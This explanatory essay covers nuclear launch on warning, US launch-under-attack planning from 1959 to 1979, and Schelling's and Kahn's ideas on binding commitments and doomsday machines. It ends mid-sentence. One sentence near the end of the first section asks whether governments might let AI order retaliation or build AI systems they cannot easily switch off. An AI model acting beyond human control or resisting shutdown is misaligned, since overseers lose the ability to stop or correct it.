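# Launch on warning, the Soviet Perimeter system and the deliberate removal of the power to stand down

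## What is the power to stand down, and what must a reader know about nuclear retaliation?

States with nuclear weapons try to prevent attacks by threatening to retaliate. The power to stand down is a government's ability to decide against that retaliation, or to halt it after a system has started to carry it out. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built missiles and command systems that left very little time to use this power. Some strategists also thought a state might gain by having less of it, because an enemy would then be more likely to believe the threat.

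The Japan Times (2017) described a scenario the American system is built for. An officer wakes the president at three in the morning and reports that Russia has just launched 100 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which carry nuclear warheads between continents in about half an hour. Detecting the launch and reaching the president took a few minutes, so the missiles are roughly 25 minutes away. The president can fire America's land-based missiles before the Russian warheads reach them, or wait.

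Firing now keeps those missiles from being destroyed on the ground, but the warning may be false, and a launched missile cannot be recalled. Waiting shows whether the attack is real, but the country may lose most of its land-based missiles, its president and the communication lines that would carry an order. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of US launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, lists waiting for the attack to land among the president's options. Only the president can legally order a US nuclear strike.

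### What the threat depends on

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would lose more than it gained. A first strike is the attack that opens a nuclear war, and a second strike is the victim's retaliation. Deterrence depends on the second strike, because an enemy who could destroy all the victim's weapons in a first strike would have little to fear. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that US doctrine in the Cold War therefore required the country to be able to retaliate even against a massive attack that came with little warning.

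An attacker can try to prevent retaliation by destroying the weapons (a disarming strike) or by killing or cutting off the leaders who could order their use (a decapitating strike). Brown and Lewis write in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* that as arsenals grew, planners worried less about disarming strikes and more about decapitation. The United States dug bunkers, put a command post in an aircraft and gave a military aide the "football", a briefcase that lets a president order a launch from anywhere. Soviet leaders feared decapitation much more than the Americans did. They cut a command post into granite in the Urals and built Perimeter, a system of command rockets that broadcast launch orders when other communication links are gone.

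Weapons also differ in how long leaders can wait before using them. An enemy cannot reliably find a submarine at sea, so its missiles can be fired later. A bomber can take off on a warning and turn back if the warning proves false. A missile in a fixed silo sits at a location the enemy knows and cannot be recalled after launch. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) therefore argues that leaders would feel the most pressure to fire silo missiles early and hardly any to fire submarine missiles early.

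Some planners treated early firing as a cheap cure for this weakness. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory agency of the US Congress, examined the idea for a new missile, the MX. According to its report, *MX Missile Basing*, leaving the missiles in vulnerable silos and planning to launch them before Soviet warheads arrived would cost billions of dollars, against tens of billions for the other ways of protecting them. The agency found that firing at once sacrificed little or nothing of purely military value, since the targets would be the same in the first minutes as in the following days. But leaders would have no time to study the intelligence, try diplomacy or work out what the attacker intended. The agency doubted, though, that a commander who waited would always know much more in the hours after a nuclear attack.

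### How half an hour disappears

A land-based missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) estimates that a missile from a submarine near the coast might take half that. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated even shorter times for submarine missiles, 5 to 10 minutes for coastal targets such as Washington and 8 to 15 minutes for the middle of the country. Its analysis still allowed the full half hour for an attack on US missile silos, because it assumed that Soviet submarine missiles near the coast were too few and too inaccurate to be the main threat to them.

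*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) breaks the half hour into steps. Bruce Blair had been a launch officer for Minuteman, the American silo-based missile, and became the best-known critic of the system he had served. His timeline assumes that Russia launches first and that the president decides to fire before any warhead lands.

| Minutes after Russian launch | Step |
| --- | --- |
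| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the rocket plumes |
| 4 | Warning teams must rate their confidence that the threat is real |
| 4–9 | If the rating is medium or high, the president and any reachable advisers join a call |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles, and warning teams confirm the attack |
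| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room transmits the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | American ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire |
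| 50–60 | American warheads strike Russia |

The first ten minutes pass before the president has heard the options. The order, the crews' checks and the launches take up another ten between the president's choice and the first explosion. That leaves seven minutes for deciding. Other estimates range from the two or three minutes that Lewis, writing alone, allows for weighing options, through the Congressional Research Service's "less than 10 minutes", to the twelve at most that Brown and Lewis cite. The estimates probably differ partly because some include the briefing and others seem to leave it out.

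American submarines need about 15 minutes to begin firing after they receive the order, so even if the president launches on warning, they don't fire until after the first Russian warheads have exploded. Waiting for proof of an attack would delay them by only a few minutes more. The pressure to launch quickly therefore comes from the risk of losing the missiles in silos, or from the fear that nobody will be left to give an order.

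That fear has some basis, because a submarine missile could hit Washington 5 to 10 minutes after launch, about when, in Blair's account, the president would join the call. Blair adds that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast would probably reach their targets undetected. But an attacker who wants to destroy both the leaders and the silos before the victim can respond has a timing problem. American arms control advisers discussed it in 1971, in a record published in *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) for the National Security Archive. If the attacker launches its submarine missiles and ICBMs together, the submarine missiles land first, and their explosions confirm the attack while the victim can still launch its own ICBMs. If the attacker times everything to land at once, its ICBMs must launch first, and the victim has about 20 minutes to detect them and fire.

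### Three postures on one clock

Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. In Blair's scenario, it is the salvo fired between minutes 22 and 27.

Retaliation after ride-out means absorbing the attack, then firing back with what survives. It can start at about minute 30 and has no deadline. A government could wait hours or days if its submarines, some bombers and somebody with the authority to command them survived.

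Launch under attack is harder to define. It is the US war-plan name for an option close to launch on warning. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, defined it in their dictionary as a launch after warning of an attack and "prior to first impact", which makes the two identical. Burr also records a common distinction, in which launch under attack means waiting to fire until detectors have registered a nuclear explosion. The National Security Archive (2019), an independent research group that publishes declassified records, reports a related usage at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the American bombers and ICBMs. The term there applied to commanders who had predelegation, meaning authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, but had to wait for confirmation of an attack before acting. Accounts of Soviet practice use the term for firing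 after the first explosions while the attack continues. Such a launch could be as early as minute 5 if a submarine missile lands first, or as late as minute 30 if none does.

American officials and historians often use "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" interchangeably, so a reader who finds "launch under attack" in a US document cannot tell from the term alone whether the plan required a nuclear detonation before launch. The difference matters because sensors can mistake other things for missiles, whereas the Office of Technology Assessment thought it very unlikely that anything in nature could imitate a nuclear detonation. Waiting for a detonation removes most of the danger of a false alarm, but it means being hit before launching.

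All three names describe when a state fires, but not whether anyone can still stop the launch. A president whose forces are ready to launch on warning may refuse to launch, and a government that plans to ride out an attack could, in principle, set up its retaliation so that nobody can prevent it.

### The three parts of the power to stand down

The first part is the ability to decide not to retaliate. An American president legally has this ability until about minute 17 on Blair's clock, but it may be hard to use. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina, in a passage that Knight-Boyle quotes, describe US policy as driving a president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security recruited students and Washington policy professionals for a virtual-reality simulation in which the participant plays the president during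 an alert. A reporter who tried it, in an account in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, rejected all three attack options and ordered a strike only after the first missiles had landed. The great majority of participants had picked one of the three, according to Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg. The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* reports a similar pattern, in which most people retaliate unless they are shown the option not to launch, which many then choose. Participants know that no missiles are coming, so this is weak evidence about real presidents, but it suggests that whoever writes the list of options has some influence over whether a leader decides not to retaliate.

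A government could also give up this part altogether. The Office of Technology Assessment mentioned, as an extreme case, a design in which leaders would decide in advance how to respond to a given kind of attack and have that response "wired into" the missile force.

The next ability is to cancel an order or deactivate a system before the weapons leave. In the American case, the time between order and launch is only minutes, and Lewis writes that presidents learn at their first nuclear briefing that they cannot countermand the order if the alarm turns out to be false. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch, so the other three crews could not stop a launch by refusing. The U.S. Department of Defense does require its command system to ensure the "termination" of nuclear operations as well as their start. Presumably that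 applies to weapons that have not yet left, such as bombers, which on Blair's timeline would need 8 to 12 hours to begin their attacks. Cancellation matters much more for a system that stays armed for hours or days until certain conditions occur, because leaders who arm it in a crisis will want a way to disarm it when the crisis passes.

The last part of the power to stand down is the ability to recall or destroy weapons already fired. Bombers can be recalled. Under the "positive control" system that President Eisenhower approved in 1958, they could fly to waiting points in the Arctic but could continue to their targets only if they received a further order. ICBMs never had an equivalent, and in 1960 planners at the National Security Council doubted that US doctrine would permit the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on a warning system's information alone.

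Engineers knew how to destroy a missile in flight. Missiles on test flights usually carried explosives that a controller could set off by radio if the missile went off course. Strategic Air Command refused to fit such devices to operational missiles because it feared that the Soviets would find a way to trigger them all in mid-flight, according to a passage by the journalist Eric Schlosser quoted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, Frankel (1990) argued that a state could secure the devices against such interference. Knight-Boyle confirms that American missiles still cannot be disarmed or recalled after launch.

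A state can therefore lose one part of this power and keep the others. The United States cannot recall a missile after launch, but its president can still choose never to launch one. A state that had automated its retaliation but fitted its missiles with destruct devices would have given up the choice to launch, though it could still destroy the missiles in flight.

The lack of a power to stand down also doesn't show that anyone wanted to be without it. Strategic Air Command turned down the destruct device to keep an enemy from disabling its missiles, and Schlosser's account of the decision doesn't mention making the American threat more frightening. Decision time was short largely because missiles were fast and silos were exposed. This raises the questions of whether any government deliberately gave up part of its power to stand down so that others would believe its threats, and whether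 governments could now do the same with AI, by letting it order retaliation or by building other AI systems that they cannot easily switch off.

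## Why might a state want to be unable to hold back?

Once enemy warheads have landed, firing back may destroy some weapons the attacker was holding in reserve, but it cannot bring back the dead. It also kills many people who had no part in the decision to attack, and may provoke another round of strikes. A leader who looked only at the consequences might hold back, and an attacker who expected this would have less to fear. The threat of retaliation would then have low credibility, meaning that its target would think it unlikely to be carried out.

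The philosopher Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, sets out two reasons for thinking that a rational leader could not be willing to retaliate on a large scale. The first is that retaliating would be suicidal, and leaders care above all about survival. The second is that a rational person cannot aim at senseless revenge. The first reason is much weaker after an all-out attack, when there may be little left to protect, so the argument then depends mostly on the second.

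Some threats don't have this weakness. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a state sometimes threatens only what it would want to do anyway, such as fight back against an invader. The difficult threats are those to do something that hurts both sides and that the threatener would never want to do, before the event or after it. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he put the line between the two kinds roughly at the national border. Nobody thought Churchill had to recalculate Britain's interests before promising to fight on the beaches, whereas going to war over Poland was a matter of policy.

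A threat to answer a nuclear attack on one's own cities is already more credible than a threat to risk those cities for an ally. Most of Schelling's examples therefore concern distant places, such as Berlin or Quemoy, an island off the Chinese coast. A state probably has less to gain by binding itself to retaliate for an attack on its own cities.

### Tying one's own hands

Schelling's remedy, first published in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), is to give up some freedom of choice voluntarily and irreversibly. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer can say he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, so the seller can see that the buyer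 would refuse it and that the choice is between $16,000 and no sale.

The bet is a commitment device, a way for an actor to limit its later choices so that others believe what it says it will do. The buyer gains by making one of his own options worse.

The same book contains a driver who speeds up so that he cannot stop. If the other driver realises this, he has to yield, because only he can still prevent the crash. Schelling compared the tactic with the legal doctrine of "last clear chance", which holds responsible whoever had the final opportunity to avoid an accident. In the better-known version, two drivers race toward each other and one throws his steering wheel out of the window.

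Schelling saw the same logic in the American garrison in West Berlin. Its 7,000 soldiers could not have stopped the Soviet army, but their deaths would have made it very hard for the United States to stay out of the war. Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, where they could hardly have retreated under fire. This also put pressure on the United States to rescue them.

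Norway and Switzerland went further, on paper, and ordered their forces to ignore any command to stop fighting. A Norwegian directive of 1949 required officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order, and to treat orders to stop as false. A Swiss order of April 1940, which every soldier received in his service book, declared any such instruction to be enemy propaganda. These orders took away part of the government's power to stand down, but they applied to ordinary military resistance, not nuclear retaliation. Schelling thought they were mainly meant to maintain discipline and morale, but that their possible deterrent value was worth considering.

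Schelling was more skeptical of automatic nuclear threats. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks into Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and Khrushchev's colleagues repeated the last word in chorus. Schelling granted that this might intimidate somebody, but he doubted that the American government should rely on a similar ritual, because a government that has to appear responsible in its foreign policy cannot keep up an appearance of recklessness forever.

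Still, he did not think a binding suicidal threat would be crazy in principle. If the United States could commit itself irrevocably to the threat, and could be sure that Soviet leaders understood this and controlled their own actions, it would never have to carry it out. But the Soviets would be hard to convince, since they would expect the Americans to find a way out.

### Can a leader simply resolve to retaliate?

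If a leader sincerely intended to retaliate, and the enemy could tell, the state would not need a device to commit it to retaliating. The philosophers Gregory Kavka and David Gauthier disagreed over whether a rational leader could have such an intention.

Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) imagines a defender who can prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by intending to harm innocent people if it happens. Carrying out the intention would be wrong, but forming it could still be right because so much is at stake. Kavka wrote in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* that such intentions "may pave the road to heaven", since they can prevent serious offences without harming anyone.

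A rational and good defender cannot form the intention to retaliate. He knows that when the moment comes he will have decisive reasons not to act on it, and he cannot sincerely plan to do what he knows he will reject. He could form the intention only by corrupting himself, deliberately becoming someone who would go through with it. Kavka thought this would be wrong too.

Gauthier replied in a 1984 paper that retaliation can be rational even when holding back would be better for the defender. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) lays out the reasoning. If intending to retaliate gives the defender the best expected outcome, it is rational to intend to retaliate. If it is rational to intend an act, it is rational to perform it when the occasion arises, so the defender should retaliate.

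Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement between Gauthier and Kavka. Suppose the defender loses 100 if attacked, and 150 if he also retaliates. If he does not intend to retaliate, the chance of attack is 50% and his expected loss is 50. If he does, the chance is 1% and his expected loss is 1.5. Gauthier's defender forms the intention and acts on it even if the attack comes. Kavka's defender sees that once the attack has happened, retaliating would only add another 50 to his losses. Because he can foresee this, he cannot sincerely form the intention in the first place.

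The philosopher David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains* (1984), sided with Kavka on this point, though he thought most of Gauthier's paper was right. He especially approved of Gauthier's care in separating the paradoxical cases of deterrence from the many that involve no paradox because the defender would want to retaliate and so has no trouble intending to.

Gauthier himself later seems to have changed his view. He wrote that his argument in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) built on earlier papers, including the one from 1984, but sometimes departed significantly from them. MacIntosh later summarised one of its rules, which is that it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect this to leave your life worse than if you had never had the intention, and so it is never rational to form such an intention. A failed nuclear threat looks like a clear case, because the defender has suffered the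 attack anyway and retaliating would add to the loss.

If Kavka is right, a perfectly rational leader can't commit to retaliation by willpower alone. An external mechanism avoids this problem because it can fire without the leader first judging retaliation worthwhile. Whether anyone should install one is a separate question.

### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military, described the most extreme version of the idea in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His Doomsday Machine would be a computer connected to enough nuclear bombs to destroy the earth. It would set them off automatically if the United States were attacked, and nobody could stop it.

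Kahn used the doomsday machine to dramatise the orthodox view of the time, that any nuclear war would be instant, total and unstoppable, according to the introduction to *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), an excerpt in *Air Force Magazine*. He thought that view was nuts, and he was not proposing to build the machine. But his former colleague Daniel Ellsberg recalls, in a passage published by WTTW, a Chicago broadcaster, that Kahn believed he could design such a device, and that it would take less than ten years and be relatively cheap.

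Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable, according to a summary of his ideas by the Hudson Institute, the think tank he co-founded. The machine is frightening, and no last-minute doubt or appeal could stop it. In a passage on QuoteWise's quotations page *Herman Kahn*, he even granted that it maximised the probability that deterrence would work, and he counted a low probability of accidents and miscalculations as part of that.

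He still called it "totally unsatisfactory" because deterrence might fail. The machine would then kill too many people, and too automatically, with no one able to intervene or make a final decision. Giving leaders reliable control over it would not have satisfied him either. He doubted that the United States or NATO would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world.

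This objection holds even if the machine makes war much less likely. Suppose an ordinary arsenal leaves a 1% chance of a war that kills 100 million people, or one million expected deaths. A Doomsday Machine cuts the chance to 0.1%, but the war now kills three billion people, roughly the world's population in 1960, so expected deaths rise to three million.

Kahn also considered a milder arrangement, the Homicide Pact, in which a failure of deterrence would automatically destroy the two opponents but not the rest of the world. In a passage that QuoteWise reproduces, he said it had many of the same drawbacks in a less extreme form. The pact is closer to what a government might build, so his objection to the world-destroying machine also applies, though less strongly, to real systems that would retaliate automatically.

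### Leaving something to chance

Schelling described a way to threaten mutual disaster without promising it, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". One side starts a process that could end in disaster and that neither side can be sure of stopping.

In one of his examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on the driver of a car. The driver floors the accelerator and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker doesn't have to believe that the driver would crash on purpose, because at that speed the car may crash anyway. But the driver runs the same risk from the moment he speeds up, so it has to be small enough for him to bear while the hitchhiker decides. If the car were safe below 60 miles an hour and certain to skid off the road at 60, the driver would have no threat to make, because the hitchhiker would know that he would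 never choose certain death.

Schelling thought that the risk of accidental war could deter aggression in a nuclear crisis. Soviet aggression put American forces on higher alert, which raised the chance of a false alarm, a panic or an unauthorised act. Soviet leaders who were sure that no president would deliberately start a nuclear war over a small provocation still had reason to worry about starting one by accident. A crisis that passed peacefully did not discredit the threat, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe.

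Limited war could have a similar effect. Schelling argued that if a state threatened a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war and the enemy went ahead anyway, both sides still had nineteen chances in twenty of escaping it. A state that had threatened certain war would have to start one or show that it had been bluffing.

In these cases leaders give up some practical control over events but keep the authority to decide against retaliation. Whether that is enough to deter an attack depends on how much risk the attacker will accept.

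### How likely does retaliation have to be?

Let G be what the attacker gains if nobody retaliates, L what it loses if somebody does, and p the probability it assigns to retaliation. Count not attacking as zero. The expected result of attacking is then (1 − p)G − pL. This is positive only when

p < G/(G + L).

Schelling's book has the same threshold in another form. He set the attacker's gain at 1 and its loss at X, which gives 1/(1 + X). Since X is L divided by G, the two expressions are equal.

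The table shows two invented cases. In the first, the attacker could gain 10 or lose 990, so the threshold is 10/1,000, or 1%. In the second, it could gain 100 or lose 100, so the threshold is 50%.

| Probability of retaliation | Expected result, G = 10 and L = 990 | Expected result, G = 100 and L = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | +5 | +99 |
| 2% | −10 | +96 |
| 40% | −390 | +20 |
| 60% | −590 | −20 |
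| 99% | −980 | −98 |

In the first case, a 2% chance of retaliation is already enough to deter a rational attacker, so raising the chance from 60% to 99% adds almost no deterrence. In the second case, raising it from 40% to 60% changes the attacker's decision.

An all-out attack on a country whose large arsenal can survive it is presumably much more like the first case. The second case fits an attacker who has less to gain and less punishment to face, or one who expects to destroy most of the victim's weapons before they can be launched.

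In the first case, a state still has one good reason to bind itself, because p might fall below even 1%. Retaliation requires someone who can order it and chooses to. Suppose an attacker thinks a decapitating strike would leave a 1% chance that anyone could give the order, and a 50% chance that this person would give it. Then p is 0.5%, and the attack is worthwhile. A system that launched without any leader could raise p far above the threshold.

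A system that let surviving officers give the order could also deter the attacker. If it gave a 90% chance that somebody would be able to retaliate, and the officers were still only 50% likely to retaliate when able, the overall chance of retaliation, p, would be 45%. The attacker in this example was counting on the loss of the ability to retaliate, so restoring that ability is enough to deter it, without taking the decision away from people.

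The formula also leaves out what the attacker expects to happen if it does nothing. A government that fears it is about to be attacked may think it would lose W by waiting, which raises its threshold to (G + W)/(G + L). With G = 10, L = 990 and W = 490, the threshold is 50% instead of 1%. If W is as large as L, even certain retaliation will not deter. Schelling made the same point when he wrote that a threat of massive destruction may work only with an implicit promise to leave the other side alone if it complies. A commitment that makes the enemy fear a first strike can therefore make an attack more likely.

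Making retaliation more certain than it needs to be can also harm the defender, because a threat can fail for reasons unrelated to its size, such as a misjudgment of the enemy or a message that never arrived. In the first case in the table, suppose there is a 5% chance that the attack will come despite the threat. For the defender, a prevented attack is worth 1, an unanswered attack 0, and an attack followed by retaliation −100. A threat of certain retaliation then has an expected value of 0.95 − 5, or −4.05, which is worse than making no threat. A 2% chance of retaliation still exceeds the attacker's 1% threshold, and threatening it has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.1, or 0.85.

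Schelling concluded from this model that the threatener should choose the lowest probability that still deters. He noted that the model assumes a fixed chance of failure. If enemies differ in how much risk they will accept, a more certain threat will deter a few more of them. He also worked out a version in which the threat may be carried out even though the enemy has complied, and this version also favours the smaller threat.

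### What a commitment has to achieve

A state that binds itself anyway will gain only if the other side responds as intended. Schelling's arguments imply four conditions for this.

- The other side sees the commitment in time. In *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film, the Soviet leader has installed a doomsday machine but not yet told the world when an American bomber sets it off. Until the other side knows about a device, it can't deter anyone.
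- The other side believes that the state cannot secretly reverse it. The house buyer's bet is worthless if the seller can pay the third person to cancel it. Once a threat has failed, both sides want a way out, so an enemy will suspect that the state has kept one. Proof may also be expensive, because evidence that a weapon works can help the enemy defend against it.
- The other side has not already bound itself. Schelling imagined two people who bargain by letter and whose offers become final on signature. If both sign before either letter arrives, they are stuck. A threat against somebody who can no longer turn back just makes the disaster certain.
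- The other side can avoid setting it off. Its leaders have to know what would trigger retaliation, and they need control over their own forces. The bomber in Kubrick's film flies on the orders of a rogue commander, so an earlier announcement would not necessarily have saved anyone.

The driver who throws away his steering wheel can fail on every one of these. The other driver may not see it go, because he is looking at the road or blinded by headlights. He may suspect that there is a spare wheel, or reason that a car without a steering wheel still has brakes. (Schelling's speeding driver can't stop but might still be able to steer.) If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, both are fully committed and they crash. If the road is too narrow to swerve, the other driver may understand the commitment and still be unable to get out of the way.

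A driver who throws away his steering wheel in a game of chicken commits himself to going straight whatever the other driver does. Even when this works, it resembles nuclear retaliation less than it seems to. Schelling showed with a small game that this kind of commitment is not enough for deterrence. The side making the threat has to commit to doing one thing if the other side attacks and another if it doesn't. Unlike the driver, a state that binds itself to retaliate has to detect whether an attack has happened, and it has to be right every day for as long as the commitment lasts.

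## Did the United States commit itself to launch on warning?

No declassified American directive commits a president to launch on warning. But between 1959 and 1979 the United States acquired the sensors, the missiles and finally the war plan needed for such a launch, and its officials deliberately left the Soviet Union unsure whether a president would use them. This was a weaker commitment than giving up the power to stand down, because the president kept the choice. Blair and General Lee Butler, who had both served in the nuclear forces, argued that in practice the choice had become very hard to exercise.

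### How the option entered the war plan

In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who advised President Eisenhower on science, told him that infrared sensors could detect a Soviet missile attack during launch. The United States would then have time to fire its own missiles before losing them. According to the National Security Archive, Wiesner and his fellow advisers doubted that a proposed satellite system called MIDAS would work and preferred to put the sensors on high-altitude U-2 aircraft.

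In 1960 NATO's commander argued that the alliance's missiles had to be ready to react two to five minutes after a warning. Gerard Smith, who ran policy planning at the State Department, questioned why they would need to react instantly if, as the commander had also stressed, they should be able to survive an attack. A few weeks later, planners at the National Security Council questioned launching "irrecallable" missiles on the basis of a warning system. New radars would give 15 minutes' notice at best, and the planners wanted a dependable bomb alarm that would report actual hits. Burr reads this as tacit support for firing only after a nuclear explosion had confirmed the attack.

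The position of Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defense secretary, is harder to determine. In November 1961 he assured a senator that 15 minutes would be enough to assess a warning, confer with the president, send the order and launch all the alert bombers and some of the Atlas missiles. Burr doubts this, since Atlas could not launch quickly unless crews had already fuelled it. But according to a witness who described the meeting years later, McNamara was furious when General Bernard Schriever defended MIDAS by arguing that it would make launch on warning possible. He told Schriever that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that required 10,000 Minuteman missiles. His alternative was to own so many missiles that enough of them would survive an attack. In August 1962 he refused to deploy MIDAS, partly because hardened silos had made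 early warning less important.

In October 1962 the secretary of the Air Force told Kennedy that the first twenty Minuteman missiles, once on normal alert, could all launch within thirty seconds. The Air Force wanted that speed largely to hit about 600 "time-urgent" targets, such as Soviet bomber bases and missile sites, before they could endanger the United States or its allies. The ability to launch on warning was therefore partly a by-product of plans to strike Soviet forces quickly, and need not have been intended as a signal.

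By 1968 Strategic Air Command worried about a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the Minuteman fields to keep the missiles from launching. Its planners concluded that a launch-on-warning doctrine was the best military answer but "politically unacceptable". The National Security Archive suggests this was probably because it would weaken the president's control. The planners expected the objections to fade as warning systems improved and the procedures for getting a decision became more streamlined. They also noted that crews would need different safety rules and checklists.

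A year later the idea had supporters in Congress, some of them opponents of the arms race. Senator Albert Gore Sr. and others who opposed missile defense suggested launch on warning as another way to protect the ICBMs. President Nixon's White House wanted to dismiss this as "dangerous and irresponsible". A staff paper for Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, reported that half of the initial reports from one type of radar were false, but that a new satellite might produce only one false alarm a year.

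The Defense Support Program satellites, which succeeded MIDAS, became operational in the early 1970s. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) explains that they detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust from a launch anywhere on earth. They raised the warning time for an ICBM attack from 15 minutes to nearly 30. Blair recalled practising launch on warning about a hundred times as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974.

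Analysts disagreed about how much of the half hour the launch would take. The contractor McDonnell Douglas allowed four minutes to transmit the order and eleven for crews to carry it out, because Air Force doctrine required crews to wait until all of them had finished their checks. Blair thought the eleven-minute estimate was out of date and that crews in his time needed three minutes at most. RAND estimated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles could be at high altitude seven minutes after the president's decision.

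On October 1, 1979, the option entered the US war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), under the name "launch under attack". Under the Joint Chiefs' definition, it could be used before any nuclear weapon had exploded. At first it was a limited option using only Minuteman missiles. Strategic Air Command persuaded the defense secretary, Harold Brown, that ICBMs alone could not achieve the plan's objectives, and during the 1980s planners added bombers and submarine missiles.

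### Keeping Moscow guessing

Brown had been thinking about the deterrent value of launch on warning since 1970, when he was president of Caltech and a member of the American delegation to the strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union. He told Kissinger that the ability to launch on "unambiguous" warning would make an attack on the Minuteman silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition, though he did not necessarily want to make launching on warning a doctrine. A National Security Council analyst replied that this ability might tempt either side to act too soon in a crisis.

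Some officials still thought it wiser to reassure the Soviets. Gerard Smith was by now the chief American negotiator. When his Soviet counterpart remarked that new warning systems would let governments launch their silo-based missiles before an attack landed, Smith asked whether anybody should fire missiles on a "possibly fallible" reading of such signals. He accepted that Soviet uncertainty about American intentions might deter a little, and might even help in the bargaining, but he thought a mistaken Soviet view of US policy was more dangerous. So he quoted the defense secretary, who had said he hoped no administration would ever adopt launch on warning. The senior Soviet general at the talks was unconvinced and suggested that American military manuals already assumed it.

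Five years later, Builder, Kephart and Laupa (1975) gave the opposite advice in *The U.S. ICBM Force*, a RAND report for the Air Force. They recommended building the ability to launch once the government had assessed an attack, so that no adversary would dare to assume that the missiles would still be in their silos. According to the National Security Archive, they argued against announcing it because critics would oppose it as dangerous and unstable. They also did not want the United States to depend on such a launch, since they thought that keeping the ICBMs useful was not important enough to justify "such an awesome commitment".

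President Ford's advisers discussed the same question that December, as recorded in the National Security Council minutes *SALT (and Angola)* (1975). Fred Iklé, the head of the arms control agency, warned that launch on warning could be an "accident-prone posture". Kissinger, now secretary of state, answered that the United States would never launch without the president's authority and could design its command system to guarantee this. But he opposed publicly ruling out the option, because he believed the Soviets must never be able to calculate that it was excluded. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, added, "It is not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational to the Soviets". William Colby, the director of central intelligence, said this could be a problem. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, said the ambiguity must never be eliminated. The State Department omitted this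 exchange when it later published the minutes.

The Air Force wanted to stage a demonstration in which a Minuteman missile would take off from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California in response to a satellite's report of a launch. A Pentagon official who supported the plan thought it would "add credibility" to statements that the United States could launch on warning, though he expected an emotional reaction in Congress. The deputy defense secretary cancelled it, perhaps because it was too controversial.

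These officials were using something close to Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. They wanted Soviet planners to believe a prompt launch was possible, but they did not want to make it seem certain or to take the decision away from the president. Colby's figures at the 1975 meeting also suggest that the silo missiles added little to the deterrence of an all-out attack. Some 3,000 to 4,000 American warheads, mostly on submarines, would survive a surprise attack on the silos, and he thought 600 to 800 were enough to kill the Soviet population. Uncertainty about whether the Minuteman missiles would be launched before they were hit would matter mainly to a Soviet planner who hoped to gain by destroying the silos while sparing the cities.

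### Objections inside the government

The fullest official criticism came from the Pentagon under President Carter. In *Interim Report on the PD-18 Study Modernization of the ICBM Force*, Murray (1978) sent Brown a set of papers on the future of the missiles, including one on launch under attack. That paper agreed that a credible capability might strengthen deterrence by creating "great uncertainty" in the minds of Soviet leaders, but rejected it as a way of keeping the ICBM force effective. The president and every potential successor would have to know the warning systems thoroughly and be prepared to decide in very little time. A president could decide in a few minutes, it said, but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". If an attack cut off the president, authority would have to pass at once to somebody who was alive and properly briefed, which raised constitutional questions.

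A parallel review of targeting raised similar objections but still recommended a specialised launch-under-attack option that used only ICBMs. Brown accepted this as a way to strengthen deterrence until the missiles became less vulnerable. He expected the option to be ready in 1981 or 1982, but planners put a version into the SIOP in October 1979.

William Odom, the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, tried to get it taken out again within days. He had just written *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), about a 4 a.m. conference call set off by a false radar report. In *Launch From Under Attack* (1979), dated October 8, he gave Brzezinski four reasons to ask Brown to withdraw the option:

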